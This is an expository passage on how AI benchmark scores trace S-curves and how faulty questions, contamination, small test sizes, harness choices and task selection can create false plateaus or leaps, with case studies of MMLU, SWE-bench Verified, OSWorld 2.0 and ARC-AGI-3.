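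Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) on 77 models from 21 families, which are sets of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. They reduced each model's standard benchmark scores to three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation. Within each family, the most important of these numbers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then assumed that the log-odds of success on a harder task were a weighted sum of the three numbers, estimated the weights from weaker models, and predicted the scores of stronger ones.

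Ruan and colleagues chose some of their test tasks, including three-digit subtraction, because earlier researchers had called them "emergent", meaning that models seemed to jump from near-random answers to high scores at a certain size. When they plotted enough models, they saw that the jump was the steep middle of a smooth S-curve, and they could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where it would come. In May 2024, they published predictions for future models. That September, they checked them against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the predictions held up.

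When ability improves steadily, a score that follows a logistic curve rises slowly near the floor, faster in the middle, and slowly again near the ceiling. In the debate about emergence, people saw the faster rise after the slow start as a sudden take-off. People similarly mistake the slowdown near the ceiling for a barrier at human level.

Compute alone predicted scores across model families much less accurately, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Scores that follow an S-curve as compute grows will follow the same curve over time only if the logarithm of compute, adjusted for efficiency, rises at a steady rate. If developers stopped increasing compute and found no better methods, scores would flatten at whatever level they had reached because progress in ability had really slowed.

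Ho and colleagues provide some evidence that the steady-rate assumption has been reasonable. They estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores, without using its release date or training compute. The estimates rose roughly in a straight line with release date, with a possible acceleration in 2024. The logistic formula doesn't guarantee this result. A general slowdown would have shown up on newer, harder benchmarks, where models that are near the ceiling on older ones still score in the middle of the scale.

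### Limits that move and limits that stay

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test of the S-shape in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations of models with more than 2,000 new ones, covering six benchmarks and the years 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of training compute exceed. Their curve has the same form as the formula above, with a floor, a ceiling and a logistic rise in the logarithm of compute.

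Zhang and colleagues used the 98th percentile because a maximum depends too much on luck and on how many models people submit. One small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%. They mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible reasons for such spikes, but don't try to establish the cause. A progress curve based on record scores has the same problem because records are maxima, so one freak result can create a jump followed by a false plateau.

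Zhang and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to the models of one period and checking them against the models of the next, using four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025. If a curve is right, 98% of the later models should score at or below it. The actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

This is good evidence that compute matters and weaker evidence that the curve is logistic. A flat line is easy to beat. The simple S-curve did at least as well as a more flexible rising curve, which was off by 2.4 points, but the flexible curve also passed through a logistic function that forced it to level off. The comparison did not include a Gompertz curve.

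The relationship between compute and attainable score hardly changed from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two sets of reasoning problems. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models beat the old curve more often than expected. The change was smaller on the sixth benchmark, which tests whether models follow instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the attainable score for models of a fixed size, 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, this limit rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead. They conclude that scores on some tasks quickly reach a stable limit set by model size, while the limit in mathematics keeps rising. The MMLU-Pro limit is stable only by comparison,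 since it also rose a lot, but small models still had far more left to gain there than on MATH.

The ceiling in the formula is a property of the test, unlike either kind of limit above. If larger models score higher on MMLU-Pro, the questions can't be what holds the small ones at 52%. In mathematics, a limit estimated from a curve fitted to the early 13-billion-parameter models would have reflected the training methods of the time. Model size or training methods could cause a flat stretch near a human score, so the log-odds need a ceiling based on the test itself, and the chart needs to include the strongest models available.

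## How faulty questions and small tests cap the score

A log-odds plot needs a ceiling, which has to come from checking the questions. Checkers find wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording, and questions that leave out information the test-taker needs. On coding tests, the grading program may reject a solution that does everything the task asked for.

The ceiling depends on how often a fully competent system loses the point on these questions. If the key is wrong, a competent system gives the right answer and almost always loses the point. If a question has two defensible answers, it will pick the official one about half the time. Let f be the share of faulty questions and m the chance that a competent system's answer matches the key on one of them. The ceiling is then

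c = 1 − f · (1 − m)

Suppose 8% of a test's answer keys are wrong and m is zero, so the ceiling is 92%. If AI systems improve from 90% to 99% accuracy on the sound questions, their published scores rise from about 83% (0.92 × 90%) to about 91% (0.92 × 99%). Their error rate on the sound questions falls by nine-tenths, from 10% to 1%, but their published error rate falls only by about half, from 17% to 9%.

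The true gain is 2.4 units in log-odds. An analyst who plots the published scores with a ceiling of 100% gets a gain of only 0.75 units and misses about two-thirds of the progress. A ceiling of 92% gives the full 2.4.

An expert who gets 97% of the sound questions right would score about 89% on this test, less than 3 points below the ceiling. AI scores would level off just above the expert's, however good the systems became.

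### MMLU and the plateau of 2024

MMLU scores have probably done more than those of any other test to suggest that progress slows at human level. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which had 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Students had collected the questions from free online sources such as practice exams. GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

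The expert score of 89.8% that charts usually show is an estimate, as no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on the scores of people at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams, such as about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, and made what they call an "educated guess" where they had no such data. Crowdworkers without special training did take the test and scored 34.5%.

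In 2024, leading models scored just below the expert estimate. sourc-dev's *Highest Benchmark*, an unofficial list of published scores, gives 88.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B and 88.5% for DeepSeek V3.

That April, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had already interpreted the flattening as a slowdown, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted the MMLU scores of successive OpenAI models and saw huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then only a small gain from GPT-4 to the latest GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later. He acknowledged that scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise, and that the practical ceiling might be 95%, but his "gut sense" was that models hadn't reached it yet.

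Marcus also tried a test with more room for improvement, the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections. He guessed that bright people would score 90% or more, and models scored far below that. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did only modestly better than GPT-4. This is stronger evidence of a slowdown than the MMLU plot because a ceiling can't explain it. Still, the evidence comes from one game over about a year, and both of his comparisons depend on GPT-4 Turbo, which may have been a minor update.

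Two months later, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of the questions were faulty. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject and found faults in more than 9% of those questions. Gema and colleagues then weighted the results by subject size and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty.

Many of the faults seem to come from copying. In college chemistry, the software that extracted the questions sometimes turned part of a question into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included. Other faults are harder to explain. In one formal logic question, one formula is marked correct and an equivalent formula with one fewer pair of brackets is marked wrong.

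Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. Ten leading models all scored between 55% and 60% on it, which would look like a ceiling on a chart. On the questions without faults, they scored between 86% and 93%. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 57% to 93%.

The virology scores also show why the ceiling can be higher than the share of sound questions. If models had missed every faulty question, they would have scored about 40%. To reach 60%, they must have matched the key on roughly a third of the faulty ones. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggest the models may have memorised the official answers. That is plausible for formal logic. In law, though, a common fault is that the question doesn't name the jurisdiction, and a model that assumes US law will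 often match the key without having memorised the answer.

MMLU's ceiling would be about 93.5% for a competent system that matched the answer key on none of the faulty questions, and about 96% for one that matched it on a third of them, as in virology. Marcus's guess of 95% falls between these estimates, and he was right that models hadn't reached the ceiling.

The expert estimate is probably too high for a fair comparison because it comes from real exams, where the questions were presumably complete and the answer keys mostly correct. The same people would lose points on MMLU's faulty questions and might score about 86%. If so, the 2024 models that seemed stuck just below expert level were already slightly above it.

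Scores started rising again. sourc-dev lists OpenAI's o1 at 92.3% and DeepSeek R1 at 90.8%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the ceiling, as the table shows for log-odds with a floor of 25%.

| Assumed ceiling | GPT-4o (88.7%) | o1 (92.3%) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
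| 96% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 93.5% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The same 3.6 points could therefore be a modest step or a very large one. MMLU scores don't show whether progress slowed in 2024, but broader evidence suggests it didn't, since the ability estimates by Ho and colleagues kept rising that year. Some newer models on the list score lower than o1, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88.3%, but the models differ in size, and developers may have obtained the scores in different ways.

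### Real mistakes among the faulty questions

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested whether faulty questions explain all the errors that models still make on fifteen older benchmarks, most of them simple by current standards. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions.

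On most of the benchmarks, faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Vendrow and colleagues removed 2 of 270 high-school maths questions from MMLU but 352 of 600 questions from VQA v2.0, which asks about photographs. They probably missed some faults, because their method can't catch a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key.

The other failures were real mistakes by the models, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model got everything right. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink", then asks what "it" refers to. Most models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a question from GSM8K, the primary-school maths test, that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong, although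 people get it wrong too.

A plateau at 95% can reflect both faulty questions and real model errors. Vendrow and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are usually retired hides the real errors. When scores level off, often at 90% to 95%, researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to a harder test. Progress on the last few mistakes could then slow because developers have little reason to work on them.

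### SWE-bench Verified and its broken graders

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source software projects. A system gets a description of a problem and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and must write its own fix without seeing the automated tests that decide whether the fix passes. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, so it started out much cleaner than MMLU.

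Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the record score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

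In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests pass only if the fix is written in a specific way. One task asks for a program to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests try to load a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

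If no honest solution can pass the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently are unlikely to lower it much. The estimate might be slightly too low, since OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a system could guess what some of the tests require.

If the highest achievable score is 83.6%, the record of 80.9% leaves room for only about 13 more tasks. Over the six months of slow progress, the score rose by 0.35 units of log-odds measured against a ceiling of 100%, or about 1.2 measured against the lower ceiling. The larger figure is sensitive to small changes in the score or the ceiling because the two are so close, but it shows that faulty grading could explain the entire apparent slowdown.

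The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model struggled with. Flawed tasks naturally collect there, so the figure does not mean that most of the benchmark is broken. The same thing happens when designers build a test out of questions that AI systems fail. For example, 30 of 1,000 draft questions might have wrong answer keys. If models get 90% of the sound questions right but fail all the faulty ones, keeping only the questions they fail leaves 97 sound questions and 30 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 24%.

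Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, accepted only questions that leading models had failed. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* cites a finding by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. FutureHouse blamed the incentives the organisers set for question writers. Harder tests appear to leave more room above the human score, but some of that room may come from questions whose official answers are wrong. Auditors have also found faulty items in GPQA Diamond and in OSWorld, a test of computer use.

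OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks. If every flaw blocked correct solutions, the highest possible score would be around 70%. But a broken grader can also accept wrong solutions, which raises scores, so the share of flawed tasks alone doesn't determine the limit.

### How a score can pass the ceiling

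A ceiling of 84% applies only to systems that solve the tasks from the information they receive. A system can score higher if its training data included the answers. The presence of test questions or their solutions in training data is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its tasks and the human fixes for them come from popular public projects.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 flawed ones, a system that solved them and every sound task would score about 90%, well above the supposed ceiling.

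To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of one fix, including the line numbers. The published examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

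Contamination can push scores above the ceiling, so a record of 88% on SWE-bench Verified would be as much a reason for suspicion as evidence of skill. It can also raise scores below the ceiling when ability hasn't improved, because newer models have been trained on more text about the test. Some of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% may have come from memory. Nobody has measured how much progress the flawed graders hide or how much contamination exaggerates it on this benchmark, so the curve can't show whether coding ability began to improve more slowly.

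### Measurement error on small tests

Even with perfect questions, a score on a small test is imprecise. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a system that scores 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, or three to four questions. The 95% margin of error is about 3.3 points either way, so a true score of 91% or 97% is consistent with that result. On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, the standard error at 88.7% is less than 0.3 points, which is still too large to rank the 2024 models, since they were only 0.2 points apart.

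Converting scores to log-odds makes the noise near the top more visible. On a 198-question test, the standard error is about 0.14 log-odds units at a score of 50% and 0.30 at 94%. A bend in the last two or three points of a log-odds plot could easily be due to chance, especially if an error in the estimated ceiling adds to the bend.

Luck also inflates record scores. Suppose five systems all have a true accuracy of 94% on questions like those in GPQA Diamond. If their luck is independent, the best of them will score about 96% on average. A new system with a true accuracy of 95% would usually fail to set a record, and the progress curve would stay flat even though systems had improved. In practice, the effect is smaller because the systems answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Averaging many runs also helps, but it can't remove the error from having only 198 questions.

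### How many benchmarks are saturated

The saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues computed for their 60 language benchmarks turns the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, into a single number. For a test of n questions, they calculate

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two systems, measured in units of its expected error. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached that level, 14 had an index of at least 0.9.

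The formula divides by the square root of n, where the ordinary standard error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop a few very large tests from dominating the results, but it changes the index a lot. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, the top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The formula gives an error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, which is very high. The ordinary standard error would give an error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which they would classify as low.

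Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter. When they switched to the ordinary standard error, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference alone is not statistically significant, but age remained one of the most consistent factors when Akhtar and colleagues accounted for other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index formula includes test size, n. With the same scores, a larger test always gets a lower index.

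Private test sets, whose questions the makers keep secret, were no less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark from saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Secrecy also makes it unlikely that systems have memorised the answers, even on a saturated test where they all score 98%.

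The data can't show how often faulty questions cause saturation. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also much older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Researchers may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks.

Because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling, their index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. On LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly add new questions, the top five systems scored within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. The index was 0.99 even though about a fifth of the points remained, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. Competition between developers could produce the same pattern. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that the best Chinese models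 have almost caught up with the best American ones. If several companies reach the same level at the same time, their scores will cluster on any test, even if all of them are improving quickly.

The index does not use human baselines, partly because many benchmarks have none and the existing ones are inconsistent. Some of the 29 saturated benchmarks may therefore have levelled off far above human level and others far below it, so they can't all be counted as examples of progress stopping there.

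The index is also limited because it uses scores from a single point in time, and some of the leaderboards were out of date. A temporary cluster of scores looks the same as a permanent one. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU. The test would have looked almost completely saturated, but o1 later scored 92.3%.

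## How the spread of task difficulty shapes the curve

A benchmark score is roughly the share of tasks whose difficulty lies below the system's ability. If a system can do every task that takes people up to an hour and none that take longer, its score is the percentage of tasks on the test that take up to an hour. As systems improve, they solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the shape of the progress curve depends on how the tasks are spread across difficulty levels.

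Let F(θ) be the share of tasks with a difficulty below θ, and f(θ) how densely the tasks are packed at that difficulty. If a system's ability is θ and ability grows at the rate r, then

score = F(θ), and speed of the score = f(θ) · r

The curve shows only the product of r and f, so a flat stretch can mean that ability is barely growing (r is small) or that the test has few tasks just beyond the systems' reach (f is small).

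Real systems don't have such a sharp limit. They fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, which smooths the curve.

### An even spread and a gap

Working time is a convenient measure of difficulty. Suppose the task lengths on a test are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), with a median of one hour and about two-thirds of the tasks taking between 15 minutes and four hours. If the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every four months, the score rises from 16% to 31%, 50%, 69%, 84%, 93% and 98%. The gains shrink from 19 points to fewer than 5 because few unsolved tasks remain, even though the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate.

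The spread also determines how steep the curve is. If every task took between 50 and 70 minutes, the score could rise from very low to very high within a few months.

Now suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 80 take people about 30 minutes and 20 take about 16 hours. Since 16 hours is 32 times as long as 30 minutes, the two clusters are five doublings apart. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 20 months to grow from one to the other. In the table, each doubling of the horizon multiplies a system's odds of solving any given task by eight.

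| Month | Time horizon | 30-minute tasks solved | 16-hour tasks solved | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 minutes | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 hour | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| 8 | 2 hours | 98% | 0.2% | 79% |
| 12 | 4 hours | 100% | 2% | 80% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 100% | 11% | 82% |
| 20 | 16 hours | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 24 | 32 hours | 100% | 89% | 98% |

The score rises about 3 points between months 8 and 16 and about 16 points over the next eight months, even though the underlying rate of progress is constant.

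The plateau is this clear only because success drops sharply as tasks get longer. If each doubling of the horizon only doubled the odds of success, the scores would be 41%, 55%, 66%, 75%, 82%, 88% and 92%. The curve would still flatten, but it would have no plateau at 80%.

### Why the gap can fall at the human baseline

The plateau can fall near the human baseline even though this arithmetic doesn't involve people. If the test's makers give each person two hours per task, people will finish nearly all of the 30-minute tasks and none of the 16-hour ones. The human baseline will then be just under 80%, and AI scores will stall near it for most of a year. If the makers instead paid people to work for as long as they needed, the baseline might be 95%, and the same AI scores would stall well below it.

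A time limit doesn't always lower the baseline, because it can also affect which tasks get into the test. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the set of small games without instructions, testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. The designers sent a game back for changes unless at least two of its ten testers completed it. A game that took everyone an hour could not have passed, so the test has no cluster of games too long for its testers.

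### Telling a gap from a slowdown

Researchers can tell the two apart by tracking scores separately for each band of difficulty. In the example, systems go from solving 50% of the short tasks to 98% in eight months. If progress is steady, they make the same improvement on the long tasks between months 20 and 28. If the horizon doubled only every eight months from month 8 onward, they wouldn't solve half of the long tasks until month 32.

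This difference appears late in the total score. At month 16, the score would be 80% with the slowdown and 82% without it, a gap smaller than the 4-point standard error on 100 tasks. For much of the plateau, the test can't distinguish steady progress from a serious slowdown.

The shape of the whole curve is a weaker check for a slowdown. When task lengths are log-normal and progress is steady, the top half of the curve mirrors the bottom half. A top half that rises more slowly than the bottom could therefore indicate a slowdown, but a few very hard tasks would produce the same shape.

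*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and collaborators, introduces a test of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim using emails, bank records and an old company website. Two annotators timed each task, and the median was about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. The paper also breaks down scores by task length. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and 17% to 19% of those between 45 minutes and about two and a quarter hours. It completed 5% of the tasks in the next band and none of the 17 longest. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same pattern of scores.

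This breakdown covers one generation of models, so it shows which tasks remained unsolved but not how quickly systems were improving in each band. Repeating it with later models would show that, but only roughly, because each band has 17 to 25 tasks and a single task changes the band's score by 4 to 6 percentage points.

The breakdown also suggests that human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. METR's estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, yet its successor, Opus 4.7, completed only 20% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, 44% were hard for AI systems (five models averaged less than 30% of the available credit) and only 11% were easy. For example, a hotel booking site has a pop-up that keeps moving. A person closes it easily, but a system that works from screenshots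 clicks where the button used to be. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software tasks transfer only partially to general computer use.

A band of short tasks can therefore have its own plateau if it mixes routine work with tasks that demand quick reactions. Grouping tasks by both length and what makes them hard for AI would help detect this.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

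When models can complete most of a test's tasks, researchers usually build a harder test, and the curve starts again at low scores. The models that scored 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes, fully completed 13% to 21% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

OSWorld 2.0 has two scoring rules. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether the claim form contains the right amount. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit a system earns, and full completion is the share of tasks on which it passes every checkpoint. At launch in June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

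A small difference in partial scores can become a large difference in full completion rates. If a task has 27 checkpoints and a system passes each one 97.5% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task only about half the time. Real checkpoints are far from independent. If they were independent, a system that passed each one 54.8% of the time would almost never complete a task, so Opus 4.8 must have got everything right on some tasks and very little on others.

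The two scores can also show different amounts of progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Epoch AI charts full completion, while Steel, which tracks results on agent benchmarks, ranks systems by partial score.

Scores have risen a lot since the launch, but it is hard to say exactly how much. The official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which was current to early September. Later results come from AI developers and the benchmark's partners, who used different set-ups. The table combines the launch results with later ones from Steel and from *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page by Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark.

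| System | Who ran it and how | Full completion | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's makers, at launch | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's makers, at launch | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Highest result on Snorkel AI's page | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, August version of the test | 32.0% | 66.9% |
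| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline part of the August version | Not given | 72.6% |

Steel warns against mixing the June and August versions because both the tasks and the grading changed. Snorkel AI lists two results for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 13 points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher result, 44.33%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108. It would match 43 out of 97, so the run may have left some tasks out.

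The most cautious comparison is between Opus 4.8 at launch and the lower result for Opus 5, because both runs used the maximum effort setting and allowed several actions per step. Full completion rose by 11 points and the partial score by 14. In log-odds, each rose by about 0.6, so progress was similar on both measures, assuming the runs used comparable versions of the test.

Limits on AI systems can also create a plateau, much as time limits do for people. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 4.6% of the tasks with a limit of 150 steps per task and 13.9% with a limit of 500, while GPT-5.5 completed 13% under both limits. A chart of the 150-step results would show Opus 4.7 far behind GPT-5.5, partly because Opus 4.7 ran out of steps.

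### ARC-AGI-3 and the jump to human level

Scores restarted even lower on *ARC-AGI-3*. The best score at its launch in March 2026, as rescored in April, was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The games are short for people, whose successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. They are hard for AI systems because the systems must work out the goal and the rules without being told.

The scoring rule makes early scores very low. For each level that a system completes, it earns

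level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, using the higher of the two middle values when there is an even number of people. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets 6%. The test stops a system at about five times the human figure. Later levels count for more, so completing only the first of five levels earns at most one-fifteenth of the credit for a game.

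Suppose a system can complete every level and halves the number of actions it needs every six months. Its score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%, then stays there because a game's score can't exceed 100%. The curve is steepest just before human level and flat after it, even though efficiency improves at the same rate throughout. Plotting the ratio of human to AI actions, without squaring or capping it, would show whether progress had stopped.

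By September 2026, the record was much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A system would get that score if it completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions, and this one lets any developer's model carry forward notes it selects. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives Astra's score as 99.9%, but that figure comes from a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long histories. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra beat the human efficiency baseline on 96% of levels. His figure presumably also comes from the second harness,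 since beating the baseline on that many levels would give a score above 90%.

Joining the 0.50% and 99.9% scores would therefore count a change of software as progress by the model. Such changes can have a large effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game when it was allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when that grew too long. With the official harness, no leading model had got past the game's first level.

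Results with the best available harness are useful for judging what a product can do, but a progress chart needs the same conditions for every model. Harnesses tuned to particular games are a worse problem. In tests before the launch, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Using a different set of games can also change the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% from July 2026 for a system called Tycho, but that score is for the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which developers can study in advance.

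### Choosing tasks that current models fail

Designers of a new benchmark usually want room for scores to rise, so they look for tasks that current AI systems can't do. A low starting score is therefore partly a result of how they chose the tasks.

Suppose designers draft 400 tasks, and a system has a 50% chance of solving each one on any attempt. They run it once and keep the 200 tasks it fails, so its score on the new test is 0%. If they run the same system again, it will solve about 100 of them and score 50%. The progress curve will show a 50-point gain even though the system hasn't changed. The gain would be smaller in practice because systems fail some tasks every time. Designers could remove much of this false gain by running the system several times before choosing the tasks, and again afterwards to get the starting score.

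Selection can also happen through the choice of what to test. *ARC Prize 2025* describes ARC tasks as hard for AI systems but easy for people, and *ARC-AGI-3* defines the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between the two. As AI improves, the designers look for a new kind of task that it still does badly. The 0.50% result was good evidence of a specific weakness in the models of early 2026, but not of slow progress in general, because the designers had looked for a weakness.

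XLANG Lab selected the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 mainly for their complexity, variety and feasibility, and ran AI systems on them to find loopholes and unfair grading. The benchmark's low starting scores may therefore be due more to the length of the tasks and the requirement to get every checkpoint right than to selecting individual tasks because AI systems failed them.

### Joining old tests to new ones

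Plotting an old test and its successor as one line can make steady progress look like a collapse, a stall or a leap. In a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, the winning program scored 12.58% on three hidden games. When the full test launched seven months later, the best score was 0.50%. The winner was a small program built for the competition, while the 0.50% came from a general-purpose model on a different set of games, so joining the two scores would wrongly suggest that AI had got much worse.

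On a single line across successive tests, progress seems to stall when scores drop with each new test. On computer tasks, the line would fall from above 80% on the original OSWorld to 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, then rise to between 31% and 44%, so AI would seem no better than before. Progress seems to leap when systems happen to be on the steep part of the new test's curve. If scores on the old test had been flat for a year, the sudden rise on the new one could look like a breakthrough, although the systems may have been improving at the same rate all along.

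Researchers need the same systems' scores on two tests to join them properly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original test, and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. In log-odds, these scores are 1.6 and −1.3, so the new test is about 3 units harder for this model. If the same shift applies to Claude Opus 5, its 31.4% on OSWorld 2.0 corresponds to about 90% on the older test. Opus 5's 11-point gain over Opus 4.8 on the new test would then have been only 6 or 7 points on the old one.

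One system's scores are weak evidence for such a conversion. Ho and colleagues instead used many overlapping scores to place 38 benchmarks on one scale. A single shift also assumes that both tests measure the same ability, which is doubtful for the two versions of OSWorld. Failures on the new version mostly come from losing track of requirements, missing messages that arrive during the task and not checking the result. A two-minute task rarely exposes these problems.

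## What happened on tests that leave room above the human baseline

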